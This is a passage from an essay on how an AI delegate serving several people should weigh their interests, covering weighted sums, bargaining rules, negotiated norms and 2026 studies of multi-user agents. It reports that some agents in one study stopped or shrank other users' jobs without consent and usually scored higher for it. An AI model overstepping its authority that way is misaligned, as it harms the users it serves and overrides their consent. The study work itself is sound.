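Mennen makes the same point about a delegate that always helps whoever would be worse off. Outcome A gives two people utilities of 0 and 4, B gives them 1 each, and C gives them 4 and 0. The delegate is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or between B and C. It picks B both times, so each person expects a utility of 1. If it chose the higher total utility instead, it would pick A in the first case and C in the second, and each person would expect 2.

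This suggests a better argument for the weighted sum. Mennen thinks we could drop the assumption that the AI satisfies the expected utility axioms if we required its whole policy to be efficient, whatever the probabilities of the choices it might face. Ana and Ben care about losing gains that both could have had, even if they don't care whether their delegate satisfies an abstract axiom.

Myerson (1981) proves a related result in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. Suppose a coin toss will determine which set of deals is available. The group can plan now for both cases, or wait and apply its rule to whichever set comes up. If the rule is efficient and the timing never affects what each member expects, the rule must maximise a weighted sum with fixed weights. For two people, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that the rules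 that qualify are exactly those that use fixed weights and break ties in an egalitarian way.

Under Nash's rule, a member may want to delay agreement. Suppose the coin gives the group either the first set of deals or a gift worth 1 to Ana and nothing to Ben. If they agree before the toss, Ben gets everything from the first set to make up for Ana's possible gift, so each expects 0.5. If they wait, they split the first set equally if they get it, so before the toss Ana expects 0.75 and Ben 0.25. Ana would therefore refuse to agree until the coin had landed.

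*The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game* (Perles and Maschler, 1981) presents a rule under which two people always prefer to agree immediately. But *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) proves that the rule's axioms contradict each other for three people, so the rule wouldn't help once Cleo joined.

Peitler's own solution adds up utilities after scaling each person's from 0 for no deal to 1 for their best available deal. The arbitrator then satisfies the expected utility axioms within any one set of deals, but Peitler doesn't require the same preferences across sets. In the example, the weights are 1 and 1 for the first set and 1 and 2 for the second. All efficient deals then tie in both sets, so the delegate could still end up with gains of 1.5 and 1.

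So a delegate that expects a series of deals has good reason to fix its weights, but it can't use this argument to decide what they should be. If Ben's weight is more than twice Ana's, he gets everything from both sets, so he gains 2 in total and she gains 0. If his weight is less than hers, she gets everything, so she gains 3 and he gains 0. Both results are as efficient as a gain of 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben.

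### No worse off than without the delegate

Ben might accept weights he didn't choose if he were sure that the delegate would never leave him worse off than he'd be without one. Whether the delegate can promise this depends on the period he has in mind. Suppose its exchange rate is 1, and it gets two offers in a row.

| Deal | Change in Ana's utility | Change in Ben's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
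| Buy 1 unit of habitat for 0.8 units of relief | +3.2 | −2.2 |
| Sell 1 unit of habitat for 1.2 units of relief | −2.8 | +3.8 |
| Both deals | +0.4 | +1.6 |

If Ana and Ben can each veto any deal that makes them worse off, Ben blocks the purchase and Ana blocks the sale, and the community loses the chance to gain 0.4 units of relief without giving anything up. Without vetoes, Ben has to trust that an offer like the second one will come, and he's left with the loss if it never does.

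Even over the delegate's whole term, the condition can conflict with fixed weights. In an example from the comments on Mennen's post, one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it controls at least 90% of the universe and 0 otherwise, so no split satisfies both. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning.

Now an AI chooses for them. To leave neither agent worse off, it must give each at least a 30% chance of getting its way, for instance by flipping a coin. But an AI that weights their utilities unequally picks one agent's favourite outright, which leaves the other with no chance. An AI that weights them equally ranks the flip no higher than either outcome. So an AI that has to choose the flip for the agents' sake can't be maximising a weighted sum of their utilities.

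Some commenters rejected the condition itself because a person who has enslaved someone would be worse off if an AI freed the victim, and this is hardly a reason not to do it. But the commenter who proposed the condition was thinking about cooperation, not altruism. People who expect to lose from a project may try to stop it. *Gains from trade* similarly argues that if one side is much stronger, it won't accept weights that ignore power. So the condition may help the delegate get everyone's agreement without making the result fair.

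Someone else suggested that people can accept losing if they couldn't have predicted it. The reply was that the loss would have to be unpredictable even to someone who knew exactly how the AI worked, because otherwise people could study its design and try to shut it down.

As the commenters describe it, Yudkowsky's solution is to make the AI's utility function depend on a coin flip. If the coin picks the AI's goal before it starts, each rival expects 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the AI satisfies the axioms from then on. One commenter found this unsatisfying because the rivals had to choose the flip themselves, and the resulting AI doesn't represent their joint preferences.

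The criticism is fair if the aim is to find a utility function for the group, though it matters less to a delegate, which can act on an agreement without having preferences that explain it. The rivals' consent to the flip also supplies what step 6 lacks. But the loser has a reason to break the agreement as soon as the coin lands, so both sides need a way to make it binding.

### Norms in place of a weighted sum

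In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that an AI system serving many people should aim to satisfy their aggregate preferences. They dispute the theorem's first two premises because they think that people may find some options impossible to compare and that a rational agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that the preferences researchers collect often aren't the ones that matter. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Adding up the answers might show how much people would enjoy the model, but not whether they think developers should build it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto.

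Developers often pool preferences without thinking much about how to weight them. To train a language model on human feedback, they typically ask many people which of two answers is better and fit a single model to all the replies. According to research that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, this is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its position in everyone's rankings.

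They also raise practical and political objections to an AI that would serve all of humanity. It couldn't compute the best plan for billions of people, no company has an incentive to build it, and it would concentrate a great deal of power. They prefer many AI systems, each following norms that suit its role. The people affected would negotiate these norms, which should be justifiable to each of them on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

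Ana and Ben might agree, for example, that the delegate must never sell the last wetland and must ask before giving up more than a tenth of the community's relief. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. That's plausible for limits like these, which protect both of them.

A defender of the weighted sum can reply that the delegate still has to decide what to do within the limits. If outsiders offer habitat at 0.8, neither norm determines whether the delegate should accept. If the delegate refuses every deal that Ana or Ben opposes, they lose opportunities like the pair of trades above. If it accepts some of these deals, its choices imply something about its exchange rate, and unless those choices are consistent, outsiders can profit at the community's expense. Ana and Ben would also disagree about a norm that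 set the rate, for the same reason they disagree about habitat.

I think both sides are partly right. The political objections are much weaker against a delegate that serves two members and has a narrow task than against an AI that plans for humanity. Ana and Ben could also adopt a set of weights as one of their norms. But the weights would then need a justification that both members can accept, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require of any norm, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

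When people haven't reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let an AI follow norms that those people would hypothetically agree to. Using this approach to set weights is risky because different theories of bargaining predict different agreements, so a delegate that chose the theory would in effect be choosing the weights.

### AI agents that act for groups

Recent designs for AI agents with several users mostly leave the weights to someone else. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that serves many people, each with an "externally specified" priority weight. They test whether agents follow explicit rules about whose requests take precedence and who may see which information, and leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. In *Harness-MU* (2026), each user has a fixed level of authority within an organisation,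 and the agent maximises a sum of utilities weighted by authority. This makes sense in a company, where managers already have the right to set priorities, but Ana and Ben have no manager.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether a group does better with one shared agent or with a separate agent for each person. They built 77 scenarios in which simulated users compete for something scarce:

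- Between 4 and 16 researchers share a budget for AI computation that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want their code merged before a release deadline, but the testing system can't process all of it in time.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which means moving someone else's.
- Between 4 and 16 people share a food order or a trip, and one of them makes a particular request, such as paying more so that others pay less.

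In each scenario, either a single coordinator served everyone or each user had their own agent. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message each other.

| Setting and measure | Claude Opus 5: coordinator | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
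| Code release: value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the shared orders and trips, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget reached 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

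Much of the gap came from poor coordination. As teams sharing the budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the shared orders, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. These failures would hurt a group under almost any weights.

But the scores for the computing budget also depend on weights. Paliskara and colleagues added up the values of the finished jobs, each multiplied by a weight for the user's priority. They chose the weights themselves and didn't tell the agents, who had to infer priorities from what users said about deadlines and consequences. So the coordinator's lead shows that one agent can achieve a higher weighted sum for a given set of weights, but not that the users would accept that sum.

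One result shows that agents can score highly while exceeding their authority. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An AI judge decided what counted as consent, and the researchers didn't check its decisions against human judgement, so the exact counts are uncertain.

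Separate agents did well once they had clear instructions. In the code release, the researchers gave the agents the release manager's order of priority and had a lead agent announce which piece of code to drop. The team achieved 97% of the best possible value with both models, more than the coordinator, though in only five runs per scenario. With Opus 5, the order of priority alone was about enough.

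At the clinic, the instructions were closer to norms. Agents had to offer urgent patients a same-day visit instead of an alternative, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. Success rates rose to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5, again higher than the coordinators' rate. This fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that norms for a role can provide much of the guidance an agent needs, at least where everyone agrees on what the role is for.

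### Giving the delegate a mandate

Ana and Ben can provide the missing authority by agreeing on the weights. They would do best to bargain once, before they know which deals will come up, over the whole range they expect, because bargaining over each deal separately can leave both of them worse off. If Ben refuses to agree to any weights, the delegate can still buy habitat at prices below 1/4, sell it at prices above 4, and accept any package that both Ana and Ben want.

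They could also agree to change the weights later as compensation. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests that members could transfer weight to each other as they would transfer money. Ana and Ben share all the relief, so she can't compensate him for a purchase by giving him some of his own, but she could offer him more weight in future deals.

The agreement has to state a normalisation as well as the weights. For example, Ana and Ben could agree that one more unit of both goods counts the same for each of them and that each has a weight of 1, which gives the group an exchange rate of 1.

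Members have a reason to exaggerate their utilities if the delegate relies on their reports. Peitler designed a procedure to discourage this for his own rule. Each member proposes a deal and states how good it is for everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. If the proposals differ, the one with the highest total goes forward, and each member in turn can either accept the deal or take a payoff equal to the number the proposer gave them. A member whose number was too high takes the payoff, which leaves everyone else, including the proposer, with no deal. This works only if the members know each other's preferences well, which is more likely in a small group.

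Limits on the delegate's deals protect members from the worst results of the weights they accept. With a rate of 1, the delegate never gives more than 1 unit of relief for a unit of habitat and never accepts less than 1 when it sells one. If it buys a unit and later sells one, the community has at least as much relief as before. So Ben can lose only through habitat that the delegate buys and doesn't resell, and at most 3 per unit (he gains 1 from the habitat and loses 4 from the relief). Ana can lose at most 3 for each unit that the delegate sells and doesn't replace. If the community's habitat must stay within 5 units of its starting level, neither can lose more than 15. This limit also keeps the delegate close to the holdings for which Ana and Ben stated their rates.

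Finally, Ana and Ben should be able to review the weights, and the agreement should cover what happens when someone joins, leaves or changes their mind. For these reviews, the delegate needs to record the weights it used and how each deal affected each member, because Ana and Ben may not be able to tell from its choices alone whom it has been representing. But frequent reviews can lead to wasteful trades. If the delegate trades 0.9 units of relief for a unit of habitat, and a review then lowers its rate from 1 to 0.6, it will trade the unit back for 0.7. The community then has the same amount of habitat as before but 0.2 fewer units of relief, which neither Ana nor Ben wanted. They can reduce such losses by fixing the review dates in advance and telling the delegate to postpone large trades when a review is near.
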